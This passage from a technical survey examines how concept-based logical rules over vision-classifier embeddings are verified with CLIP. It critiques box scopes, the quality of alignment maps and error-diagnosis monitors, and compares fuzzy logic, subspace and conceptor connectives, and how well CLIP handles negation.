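When CLIP is the classifier, its image embedding replaces z and the class captions replace the head. The class conditions then also compare cosines and become linear in the same way. For each class, the researchers compute the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each coordinate i over the training images. Their boxes run from μᵢ − γσᵢ to μᵢ + γσᵢ, with γ equal to 0.25, 1 or 2.

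The solver found a counterexample in every case. The detailed results cover 37 truck rules and 32 car rules, where the largest violation was around 0.3 at γ = 0.25 and rose to about 6 at γ = 2. A difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2, so ε must be on another scale.

Mangal and colleagues suggest that either CLIP has a problem or the boxes are too permissive. The geometry of the boxes could explain most of the result. Write g for q₂/‖q₂‖ − q₁/‖q₁‖, so that the violation at z is g · z. Ignoring the class conditions, its largest value in the box is

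g · μ + γ Σ |gᵢ| σᵢ.

The score reaches this value only if all 512 coordinates move in the unfavourable direction at once. If the coordinates were independent and contributed equally, that point would be √512 × γ, or about 22.6γ, standard deviations from the average image. Even for the smallest box, this would be 5.7 standard deviations, where we would expect hardly any photographs.

The boxes may also leave out most real images. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, only about one embedding in 20 billion would have all 512 coordinates inside the box for γ = 2. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true share could be much higher. As a check, the researchers generated pictures from the average car embedding, which had recognisable car features. This supports using the average as the centre, but the counterexamples can be far from it.

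### Results for ResNet18

For ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues build the boxes from the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over a set of images, so every image in the set is inside its box. They compare three ways to choose the set:

| Box type | Images that set the limits |
|---|---|
| A1 | all images that the network assigns to the class |
| A2 | only those it assigns to the class correctly |
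| A3 | groups of images that share a pattern of neuron activity, with one box per group |

For A3, an existing method finds the patterns, giving 11 boxes for truck and 10 for car. Each class has several boxes because the network may recognise objects of the same class, such as trucks, in different ways.

The largest violations were lower for A2 than for A1 on every specification, and lower again overall for A3. This decrease would occur even if correct classification had nothing to do with concepts. The A2 images are a subset of the A1 images, so the A2 box lies inside the A1 box, and the maximum over the inner box can't be larger. The same applies to an A3 box whenever its images are among those used to build the A1 box. Mangal and colleagues had expected the decrease for a different reason. They reasoned that a network that classifies correctly should also satisfy more of the rules.

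Among the truck rules for A1 and A2, rectangular > patterned had the lowest violation, while wheels > colored-eyes had a high violation. The researchers take this to suggest that the first rule is likely to hold when the network predicts truck and the second is less likely to. However, ε measures the violation at the worst embedding in the box, not how many embeddings or photographs violate the rule, so a rule could have a high ε because of one remote corner.

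The worst embedding is also likely to be unusual. A linear program over a box always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted set, where at least 512 of the inequalities hold with equality. Only nine of these can be class conditions, so at least 503 of the solution's 512 coordinates are exactly at the lowest or highest value recorded across the images. A photograph of a truck is very unlikely to have such an embedding. Mangal and colleagues often traced violations to noise in the scope rather than to the network.

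Some counterexamples could still be real. The 95% filter accepts predicates that fail on a few training images, and if the network classifies one of those images as a truck, its embedding is a real counterexample inside the A1 box. A developer can look for these without a solver by checking the rule on every image used to build the box. If the rule holds for every image, it holds throughout the convex hull of their embeddings, so any counterexample must lie outside the hull.

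The violation was 0 for every specification in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes of type A3. Each of these boxes had equal lower and upper limits in every coordinate, so it contained a single embedding. Running the network once on the corresponding image would have given the same information, although by Theorem 1 the result extends to the image's whole fibre. The zeros also suggest that the researchers recorded negative values of ε as 0, because the largest possible ε is negative at a single embedding where con1 is clearly stronger.

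The remaining A3 boxes satisfied different sets of rules. Where a truck box satisfied a rule, the solver proved that con1 is at least as strong as con2, as measured through the alignment map, for every image that ResNet18 classifies as a truck and whose embedding is in the box. The proof covers infinitely many possible embeddings, which testing cannot do. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and compare their proofs to proofs of robustness around individual images. They did not prove any rule for all images that ResNet18 would classify as trucks.

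## Do the concept predicates mean what their names say?

When a solver proves predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears over a box, the proof is about the numbers that the representation map assigns to wheels and ears. It doesn't show that those numbers track actual wheels and ears. Mangal and colleagues expect larger vision-language models to give better maps. They also check their map statistically and leave out concepts that CLIP represents badly.

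Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function c on images and an extractor e as a function on embeddings. The extractor is good if e(f_enc(x)) is close to c(x). A proof covers e(f_enc(x)), but the developer cares about c(x). If wheels > ears has the wrong truth value on 5% of images, a proved rule can be false of the actual wheels and ears on up to 5% of images. If trucks are one of ten equally common classes, that could be half of all trucks. The developer therefore has to measure the error rate for each class, and the proof gives no more certainty about c(x) than that measurement does.

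### How closely the two spaces match

Faithful alignment, the condition that r_map(f_enc(x)) = g_img(x) for every image, would at least rule out errors from the alignment map. The learned map falls short of it. On the RIVAL10 test images its coefficient of determination, R², is 0.786. R² compares the map's squared error with the error from always guessing the average CLIP embedding:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of the average).

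A perfect map would have an R² of 1, so this one leaves about 21% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings unexplained. Mangal and colleagues consider the fit good, but it is hard to say what that implies for a strength predicate such as wheels > ears, which depends on a single direction in CLIP's space. The map could fit well overall but badly in that direction. Much of the variation among photographs of ten kinds of object presumably comes from differences between the classes, so a map that recovered little else could still have a fairly high R².

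Two photographs illustrate the mismatch. ResNet18 classifies a plane as a ship. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly from its own embedding, but as a ship from ResNet18's mapped embedding. Likewise, ResNet18 classifies a ship as a frog, and CLIP classifies it correctly from its own embedding but as a frog from the mapped one.

In both cases the mapped embedding reproduces ResNet18's mistake. This is a fault if the strengths are meant to agree with human judgement, but not if they are meant to describe what the classifier represents.

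### Agreement with class stereotypes

To validate the map, Mangal and colleagues measure the satisfaction probability of each class's predicates, such as wheels > wings for trucks, over the test images of that class. They reason that an ideal map would always give 1. For trucks and cars, the values are consistently high with both CLIP's own embeddings and the aligned map, except for truck predicates involving text. Hu and colleagues find that text predicates such as text > tail and text > horns also do poorly on trucks that ResNet18 classifies correctly, as does metallic > tail.

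High satisfaction probabilities are weak evidence that a map tracks concepts in individual images, because a map could achieve them using only the class. A lookup table could give strength 1 to every concept relevant to the class ResNet18 predicts, and 0 to all others. It would satisfy all 72 truck predicates on every truck that ResNet18 classifies correctly, or 474 of the 502 trucks in the test set. Each predicate would then have a satisfaction probability of at least 94%, although the table contains no information about whether wheels are visible in a particular photograph.

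A perfect detector could even score lower than this table. Under the 70% threshold for relevance, a relevant concept may be missing from almost 30% of a class's training photographs. On those photographs, a correct detector would not necessarily rank the relevant concept above another missing concept.

### Tests on single concepts

A better test compares images of the same class with and without the concept. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for CLIP's scores on three datasets. They added images from a second class that never has the concept. The average scores were:

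| Dataset | Concept visible | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

Changing the class moves the score by 1.4 to 4.4 points, but removing the concept moves it by less than 0.2. The images without the concept had the higher average score in 40 to 50% of comparisons; guessing would give 50%. CLIP seems to infer the concept from its usual surroundings. The experiment scores one concept at a time, but its results also cast doubt on comparisons between concepts. If the score for wheels hardly changes when the wheels are out of view, wheels > ears will usually stay true.

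Some evidence is more favourable. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) learns a projection from CLIP's embeddings to concepts and checks which part of the image activates each one. For the indigo bunting, a bird, "a blue-gray body" pointed to the right place 96.7% of the time, while "a red face" had almost no overlap with the bird. However, a blue-grey body is most of an indigo bunting, so a projection that only found the bird would also do well.

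Results also depend on the task. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared labels from vision-language models with expert labels. On some tasks the two differed considerably, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. They also found that classifiers built on poor concepts often still predicted the right class, so good accuracy does not show that the concepts are good.

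Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, address this problem by keeping CLIP's embedding space but learning the concepts in it from expert labels. Labelling as little as 1% of the data gave more accurate concepts than relying on the vision-language model alone. They conclude that the overall geometry of the space is more reliable than CLIP's concept predictions for individual images. Con_spec could use labels in the same way, but the Gaussian process they use produces curved boundaries, which a linear program could not handle directly.

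### Similar shapes and linear probes

Dankworth and Schwalbe question whether CLIP can tell "circle" from "octagon". The RIVAL10 predicates do not test this, because they mostly compare concepts that are easy to tell apart, such as wheels and tail. If CLIP does confuse circles with octagons, a round red no-entry sign could count as red and octagonal, and a network that correctly did not classify it as a stop sign would appear to break the rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe's position paper gives no measurements, but the criticism fits with tests by Kazmierczak and colleagues, in which CLIP's scores changed little when a concept was absent.

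Dankworth and Schwalbe accept that the linear probes they prefer are also noisy. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how misleading a probe's accuracy can be. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of a ResNet50, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. For each probe, they then collected 50 images it had wrongly accepted and trained a second probe to recognise them.

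The second probe was trained without the object visible, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sink and toilet. The ordinary car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because they tend to show sky.

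Some of the wrongly accepted images may have resembled the object itself, so backgrounds may not explain all of the 74%. The probes also captured something real about the concepts, since moving an embedding in the dog direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, while an irrelevant direction would raise them about half the time. Probes trained with outlines of the object relied less on the background, and for cars they responded to shiny metal parts.

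*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that spurious correlations are a particular risk in high-dimensional spaces. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had far more dimensions than training images, and every probe separated its training images perfectly. An octagon probe trained on photographs of stop signs could learn to detect red or street corners instead of octagons.

### The gap between images and captions

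Closing the gap between CLIP's image and caption embeddings might seem likely to improve concept scores. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, explain why it may not. Let g be the average image embedding minus the average caption embedding. A simple correction moves each image embedding x to x − αg and each caption embedding t to t + αg. If dot products serve as scores, the margin between two captions on the same image becomes

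x · (t₁ − t₂) − α g · (t₁ − t₂).

The first term is the original margin. The second is the same for every image, so the correction favours one of the two captions throughout the dataset and can reverse close comparisons. On ten classification datasets, accuracy rose and then fell as α increased. Setting α = 0.5 makes the two averages coincide before rescaling. At that value, the classes that the second term favours tended to gain the most predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. The same algebra applies to concepts such as wheels and ears.

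*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that a learned matrix also narrowed the gap on three of four datasets, but a narrower gap does not guarantee better predicates.

CLIP's training also doesn't constrain the distances between captions. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that two captions for the same concept can be equally close to an image and still far from each other, so the training doesn't ensure that the seventy or so captions that Con_spec averages for "metallic" lie close together.

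Developers also can't count on larger models to fix the map. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that enlarging the text encoder sometimes makes CLIP worse at classification, and that the size of the gap does not seem to explain the decline.

### What a violated predicate indicts

Suppose predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > tail fails on a real photograph of a truck. If the wheels are out of view, the specification is too strong. If the wheels are visible and there is no tail, the next step is to check CLIP's own embedding of the photograph. If that embedding also ranks tail above wheels, the problem is in CLIP or the captions. If it ranks them correctly and the mapped embedding does not, either the encoder has lost the information about the wheels or the alignment map has translated the embedding incorrectly.

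The head isn't used to compute concept strengths, so errors in the head can affect only the prediction. If the photograph shows a plane and the embedding correctly ranks wings above wheels, a prediction of truck suggests an error in the head.

Hu and colleagues automate part of this diagnosis for images that ResNet18 misclassifies. They run CLIP's caption-based classifier once on CLIP's own embedding and once on the mapped one. They record an encoder error if the two answers differ and a head error if the answers agree. When both parts are faulty, they record only an encoder error, because repairing the encoder would mean updating the head anyway.

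The test assumes that CLIP classifies the image correctly and that the alignment map is good. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. Of those 145, 61 (42%) were encoder errors and 84 (58%) were head errors. The researchers also made adversarial images by changing pixel values slightly to mislead the network. One attack reduced ResNet18's accuracy to zero, and 93% of the resulting errors were encoder errors.

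Under these rules, if an image of a ship is read as a frog in the mapped embedding, the mistake counts as an encoder error. Mangal and colleagues used an image with this pattern as evidence of imperfect alignment. Both explanations fit the pattern, and the test cannot distinguish between them because it relies on the map being good.

The length of the mapped vector cancels here too, so CLIP's classifier acts as a second linear head on ResNet18's embedding. A head error means this second head classifies the image correctly, so the embedding contained usable information. An encoder error means the second head also misclassifies the image, but a third head might classify it correctly.

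Hu and colleagues checked the method by setting the weights of a few neurons at random. When they spread this damage through the encoder, the test attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The test attributed most errors to the damaged part in both cases, but some of the 101 were false alarms. Damaging the head leaves the encoder unchanged, and the test attributed only 61 of the original network's errors to the encoder, so with the same alignment map, at least 40 of the 101 must be images that the undamaged network classified correctly. When they damaged only one block of the encoder, the test wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head.

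To find the concepts involved, they use semantic heatmaps, which are grids with one cell for each of the 324 strength predicates. For a single image, each cell is 0 or 1. For a set of images, it is the probability that an image in the set satisfies the predicate. Subtracting one heatmap from another shows which predicates distinguish two sets. Trucks with encoder errors differed from correctly classified trucks by 0.115 per cell on average, and trucks with head errors differed by 0.077. Several of the largest differences for encoder errors involved wheels or text.

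This fits the diagnosis, but the heatmaps use the same mapped embeddings as the test, so they are not independent confirmation. Also, only eight truck photographs had encoder errors, so each one can change a cell by 0.125.

The adversarial result depends even more on the assumptions. The researchers fitted the alignment map to ordinary photographs, so it may be inaccurate for the unusual embeddings that an attack produces. CLIP must also remain accurate on the altered images, but its accuracy was only 14.8% when they changed the brightness, so it cannot serve as the reference for that change.

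### Detecting errors at run time

Heatmaps can also help monitor a classifier in use. Hu and colleagues compare each new image's heatmap with two stored ones for the predicted class, one from correct inputs and one from faulty inputs. They flag the image if its heatmap is closer to the faulty one. The monitor needs the alignment map but not CLIP's large image encoder, so it takes little compute to run.

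The monitor's reported overall accuracy is about 80% for both adversarial images and ordinary misclassifications. Against a mixture of attacks, it caught 63% of the altered images and passed 85% of the clean ones. For ordinary misclassifications, detection rates for individual classes ranged from 50 to 100%, but the reported total is 16%. A weighted average of the class rates can't be below 50%, so the total must have been calculated another way.

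The per-class figures are also unreliable, because testing on a quarter of the 163 misclassified images leaves only about four per class. If the total is right, the monitor would catch about 7 of 41 errors and flag about 59 of some 1,200 correct predictions, or roughly nine false alarms for each error caught.

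## Graded truth and connectives built from geometry

In the toy network, wheels > ears is true at both (5, 0) and (1, 0.99), although a tiny error in the concept directions could reverse the second result. Because concept measurements are noisy, one option is to keep the margin between the two values and let a statement be partly true. The connectives then need new definitions, because Con_spec's "not", "and" and "or" work only on true and false. Researchers have defined them using arithmetic on degrees of truth and operations on subspaces and matrices. A developer can also write the connective into CLIP's caption and let the text encoder process it.

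### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. A graded version of wheels > ears could pass the difference in strength through a sigmoid, so that a tie gets 0.5. "Not A" usually has the value 1 − a, and there are three standard formulas for "A and B":

- product: a · b
- Gödel: min(a, b)
- Łukasiewicz: max(0, a + b − 1)

"A or B" then follows from De Morgan's law, as "not (not A and not B)". For a statement A with truth value 0.7, the formulas give:

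| Logic | A and not A | A and A | A or not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Gödel | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Classical laws require | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

De Morgan's laws and double negation hold in all three, and the order and grouping of the parts do not matter. The distributive law holds only in Gödel logic. No formula for "and" can meet both of the first two requirements in the table. When A has truth value 0.5, so does "not A", so any formula must give "A and A" the same value as "A and not A", but the classical laws require 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

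A formula that computes the probability of "A and B" from only the probabilities of A and B cannot take into account how the two are related. If each has probability 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on that relation. The Łukasiewicz formula gives the lowest possible value, the Gödel formula gives the highest, and the product is correct if A and B are independent.

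Fuzzy values carry over between inputs and embeddings if the value of each atom depends only on the embedding. The induction behind Lemma 1 then works with numbers in place of true and false, so every formula has one value per fibre. The lowest value over a scope also carries over, because the scope and its image produce the same set of values.

With graded truth, the truth regions may no longer combine like sets. Suppose a developer accepts any statement with a value of at least 0.5. Two statements at 0.7 both pass, but their conjunction fails under the product rule (0.49) and the Łukasiewicz rule (0.4). Under these rules, the region for "A and B" is smaller than the overlap of the regions for A and B. Under the Gödel rule it is exactly the overlap, because the smaller of two values reaches 0.5 only if both do.

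### Fuzzy rules for object detectors

In 2022, Schwalbe and colleagues tested whether graded truth helps in practice. They used the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person, so wherever a probe finds a body part, the detector should find a person too. A violation suggests that the detector has missed someone. They applied the rule to two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, using probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles on photographs from the standard COCO collection. They counted an image as faulty if the detector missed at least half the pixels in at least one 33-by-33 window.

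They also had to choose a fuzzy implication. One option keeps the classical definition, "not A or B". Another gives 1 whenever a ≤ b, where a and b are the truth values of A and B, and for the product logic it is min(1, b/a). If a is 0.02 and b is 0.01 at a background pixel, the second option gives 0.5, which looks like a serious violation, while "not A or B" gives 0.98. The second option raised many false alarms in preliminary tests, so the researchers used "not A or B".

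They scored the monitors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty images caught:

| Detector | Connectives | F1, alarm threshold 0.5 | F1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Boolean | 0.146 | 0.455 |
| Mask R-CNN | Product | 0.244 | 0.466 |
| Mask R-CNN | Łukasiewicz | 0.282 | 0.462 |
| EfficientDet | Boolean | 0.421 | 0.749 |
| EfficientDet | Product | 0.500 | 0.751 |
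| EfficientDet | Łukasiewicz | 0.557 | 0.752 |

Fuzzy connectives helped a lot at the default threshold but hardly at all once the threshold was tuned. The tuned scores are also less impressive given that an alarm on every image would have an F1 of 0.43. That baseline assumes that 27.7% of the images were faulty, as Schwalbe and colleagues report, a rate that fits the Mask R-CNN results. For a second rule, that every detected person should have a body part, tuned Boolean connectives did better than fuzzy ones on EfficientDet (0.118 against about 0.08) and slightly worse on Mask R-CNN.

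The rule still helped find weaknesses in the detectors. In the images with the lowest truth values, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets.

### Searching for inputs that break a rule

In 2025, Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed using fuzzy connectives to search for images that break a rule. The fuzzy value of the rule red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop_sign changes gradually with the pixels, so an ordinary gradient-based attack can try to push it to 0. A standard attack on the class alone is the special case in which the rule's condition is "true".

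They prove that the outputs that break the rule are a subset of those a standard attack accepts. They expect this smaller search space to make attacks more efficient and the resulting images more useful for retraining. That doesn't follow from the proof, since a smaller set of outputs can also be harder to reach. They plan experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet but report none.

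The choice of logic could matter a great deal. Suppose the network gives red 0.9, octagonal 0.8 and stop sign 0.95. In Łukasiewicz logic, the condition "red and octagonal" has a value of 0.7, and the rule has a value of min(1, 1 − 0.7 + 0.95) = 1. Small changes to the image leave the rule's value at exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Product logic gives the rule a value of 0.964, which does respond to small changes. A successful attack may also have fooled only the probe for red, and Dankworth and Schwalbe think that attacking concepts is probably easier than attacking the logic.

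Łukasiewicz logic is more closely connected to neural networks than the other two. Its conjunction, max(0, a + b − 1), is a ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification* (Preto and Finger, 2026) summarises algorithms that translate whole ReLU networks into Łukasiewicz formulas, provided the output layer clips its values to the range from 0 to 1. Checking robustness then means checking whether some formulas entail another. The translation can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Its variables also stand for raw inputs rather than concepts.

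### Subspaces and orthogonal negation

Another approach treats a concept as a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and counts the concept as present when the embedding lies in it. "Not" becomes the orthogonal complement, which contains every vector perpendicular to the subspace. "And" becomes the intersection, and "or" becomes the span, the smallest subspace that contains both concepts' subspaces.

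In the toy network, "wheels" is the horizontal axis, the span of (1, 0), and "not wheels" is its orthogonal complement, the vertical axis. The embedding (1, 1) lies on neither axis, so "wheels" and "not wheels" are both false there. But "wheels or not wheels" is true, because the two axes together span the whole plane.

Many classical laws still hold as equations between subspaces, including double negation, De Morgan's laws and the law that "A or not A" is always true. The distributive law fails. For example, if D is the diagonal line through (1, 1), then "D and (wheels or not wheels)" is D itself, but "(D and wheels) or (D and not wheels)" contains only the origin. Physicists call this structure quantum logic.

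All inputs in a fibre have the same embedding, so truth values based on whether that embedding lies in a subspace still carry over. But of the three connectives, only "and" is a set operation that preimages preserve. For example, the toy input (1, 1, 0) is in neither the preimage of "wheels" nor that of "not wheels".

For some encoders, this negation can't be defined on the input side, because knowing which inputs satisfy A isn't enough to determine which inputs satisfy "not A". Suppose an encoder has two outputs and neither is ever negative. The lines through (1, −1) and (1, −2) then have the same preimage, the inputs with embedding (0, 0). But their orthogonal complements, the lines through (1, 1) and (2, 1), can have different preimages.

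### Conceptors

Real embeddings almost never lie exactly in a small subspace. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, introduced a graded version, a matrix that keeps some directions more fully than others. To fit a conceptor C, take example vectors z, average the matrices z zᵀ to get R, and compute

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and α, the aperture, controls how much gets through. If the examples have average squared size r along one of R's principal directions, C multiplies that direction by r/(r + α⁻²). When the inverses exist, the connectives are

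¬C = I − C,

C ∧ B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹,

C ∨ B = ¬(¬C ∧ ¬B).

In one dimension with α = 1, a concept with r = 4 has the conceptor 4/5 = 0.8, and one with r = 1 has 0.5. The negation of 0.8 is 0.2. "And" gives 1/(1.25 + 2 − 1), about 0.44. "Or" amounts to adding the two R matrices, so it gives the conceptor for r = 5, which is 5/6, about 0.83.

For two numbers a and b, the conjunction simplifies to ab/(a + b − ab), so one-dimensional conceptors are another fuzzy logic. When A is 0.7, "A and not A" is 0.27 and "A and A" is 0.54. For matrices of any size, Jaeger proves De Morgan's laws, double negation, commutativity and associativity, and reports that distributivity and absorption fail. C ∧ C is C with its aperture divided by √2. It equals C only if every multiplier is 0 or 1, in which case the operations are the subspace operations above.

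A conceptor formula produces a matrix C, and a natural way to turn it into a truth value at an embedding z is zᵀCz/‖z‖². For a subspace, this is the share of the embedding's squared length that lies inside it. The matrix is fixed in advance, so the value is constant on each fibre. But the value of a compound formula doesn't depend only on the values of its parts. At (1, 1), the wheels axis and the ears axis each score 0.5. "Wheels and wheels" also scores 0.5, as it should, but "wheels and ears" scores 0 because the two axes meet only at the origin. An embedding with plenty of both concepts therefore gets the lowest possible score for having both. Conceptor conjunction keeps only the directions that two concepts share, so it doesn't measure whether both are present.

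### Conceptors as filters for language models

Jaeger designed conceptors to control recurrent networks. More recent work uses them to steer language models, by multiplying an internal vector by the conceptor matrix as the model generates text. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) compares this with the usual method of adding a fixed vector. On the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, conceptors produced the right antonym 52% of the time, against 21% for addition, and the right capital city 82% of the time, against 32%. Centring the data raised addition's score on capitals to 64%, still below the conceptors.

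They also used "and" to combine conceptors for two tasks, such as translating into French and giving the antonym. On all three combined tasks, this did better than averaging the two steering vectors, but on two of them it did not beat a single vector computed from examples of the combined task.

The usefulness of "and" seems to depend on how much two concepts overlap. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 and found about 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, and about 0.50 for attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights. They gave Gemma-2-2B multiple-choice questions with four options, of which one matched both concepts, two matched one concept each and one was neutral. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, "and" raised the probability of the option matching both from 0.29 to 0.34. "Abortion and not LGBTQ rights"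 raised the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. These shifts are modest and come from the best settings for each method.

The same study reports that conceptors caused degenerate output, such as endless repetition, in 13% of configurations when the filtered vector was blended with the original, compared with 58% for vector addition. Replacing the original vector entirely was more effective but caused degenerate output in 38% of configurations.

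The meaning of "not" depends on which examples the conceptor was fitted to. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), a later paper by the same group, distinguishes fitting a concept to opposite poles, such as praise and criticism, from fitting it to presence and absence. A sentiment conceptor fitted to both poles keeps directions that carry either, so its complement weakens both and is closer in meaning to "unemotional" than to "not positive".

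Even the weakening can disappear in practice. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied the map

h ↦ m + β(I − C)(h − m),

where h is the internal vector, m is the average for the concept and β is a gain, here 2. They fitted it for seven traits, including sycophancy, in three models. The largest multiplier in any of the 21 conceptors was 0.17, so I − C kept at least 83% of every direction, and doubling turned that into an expansion by a factor of at least 1.66. The supposed suppression filter enlarged every deviation from the average.

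To see what the matrix C contributed, they removed it for four of the traits and kept everything else. The text changed in 285 of 480 paired responses, but the complete map did not consistently suppress the trait better than the map without C. With a larger aperture, the filter does shrink some directions, but they did not test the models' behaviour at that setting.

They also point out that I − C is invertible, so it removes no information. A newly trained linear probe recognised the traits with 89.3% accuracy both before and after filtering. LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, reduced this to 66.3%.

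### Connectives inside the caption

With CLIP, a developer could compare images with captions such as "no wheels" or "wheels and metallic" instead of using the algebra. Under the aligned map, Theorem 1 applies to these captions as it does to single-concept captions. Whether "no wheels" behaves like a negation depends on the text encoder.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on COCO photographs and found that its similarity scores mostly don't reflect logical connectives. CLIP detected single objects well, scoring an image with the object higher than one without it 88% of the time. But the images ranked in almost the same order for the captions "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "A and B", images with both objects had the highest average score in only 60% of pairs. For "neither A nor B", images with neither object did not have the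 highest average score in any pair. Replacing "and" with "or" changed the order about as little as a trivial rewording did. Whatever the connective, the score for a compound caption was close to the average of the scores for its two concepts.

With scores like these, hardly any law of logic survives. An image that matches "wheels" well also matches "no wheels" well.

Other tests gave similar results. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) found that most CLIP-type models scored near the 25% expected from guessing on four-way questions with negation. The best result was 39%, and newer models did no better. Training data is a likely cause. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of training captions, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that captions with negation often don't match their images.

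There are geometric limits too. *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) defines a strict standard in which an image must have a cosine of 1 with any description that is true of it, and −1 with any description whose negation is true. It proves that no CLIP-like model can meet this standard for all the connectives. For example, the standard places conflicting requirements on the captions "wheels" and "ears". If an image contains both wheels and ears, both captions must point in exactly the same direction as the image, and therefore as each other, but if another image contains wheels and no ears, the same two captions must point in opposite directions.

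Cosines don't have to be exactly 1, and a weaker standard allows more ways to express logical connectives geometrically. Reversing a caption's vector reverses its ranking of images, so a single direction can express negation. Conjunction is harder because comparing two captions always gives a half-space of embeddings, but the region where wheels > ears and metallic > ears are both true is usually a wedge, which no single comparison can reproduce.

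CLIP's embeddings contain some information about negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found a direction associated with negation and used it to make CLIP respond to "no" without retraining. Alshehri and colleagues split each compound caption's vector into a part explained by the concepts alone and a remainder. For "no X", the remainder ranked images correctly 68% of the time, but the concept part outweighed it. For "neither A nor B", the remainder was right only 17% of the time, so amplifying it would not help. The problem comes from matching images and captions by cosine similarity, and not all vision-language systems have it. Multimodal language models, for example, usually answer simple yes-or-no questions about an image well, which is why Sammani and colleagues use them as judges.

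Applying the connectives outside the encoder works much better. Alshehri and colleagues score each concept separately, convert the score to a number p between 0 and 1, and use 1 − p for "not", a harmonic mean for "and", and a mean close to the maximum for "or". For "no X", images without the object outranked images with it 88.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the original CLIP and at most 19% for six fine-tuned versions. On a benchmark of five kinds of logical caption, their full method raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%, while the best fine-tuned model reached 73.2%.

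As in Con_spec, captions name single concepts and the logic combines them. Accuracy depends on good concept scores. It was 90.4% where CLIP detected the concepts reliably and 76.0% where it did not. COCO's whole objects are also easier for CLIP than the parts and attributes that Kazmierczak and colleagues tested, where its score barely changed when the concept was missing. The harmonic mean also differs from a classical "and", which always gives "A and not A" a value of 0. When A has a value of 0.7, the harmonic mean gives 0.42, higher than any of the fuzzy conjunctions.

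Scoring concepts separately loses track of which object has which property, something a caption could express in principle. A photograph with rubber wheels and a metal fence can score high on both "metallic" and "wheels", so their conjunction doesn't mean "metallic wheels". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* shows that the information may still be in the image embedding. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings could detect an odd object, such as a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, but matching images to captions could not. For a concept like "metallic wheels", a developer would do better to train a probe and treat the concept as a single atom.

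### Why classical laws require set operations

Any function of the embedding alone is constant on a fibre, whether or not it behaves well as a logic. This includes fuzzy degrees, conceptor scores and caption cosines when they are computed only from the embedding. Classical logic also requires "not", "and" and "or" to act on truth regions as complement, intersection and union, which preimages preserve. A developer can combine graded measurements with classical rules by applying a threshold to each concept before applying the connectives.

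## Concept rules over language-model activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces one vector per token, and the model uses the last layer's vector for the latest token to score candidates for the next token. We can split such a model into an encoder and a head, as with an image classifier, and ask whether an embedding represents a concept such as "bridge" or "threat". But a text has an embedding for every token, so a formula can be true of one token or of the text as a whole.

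### Sparse autoencoders

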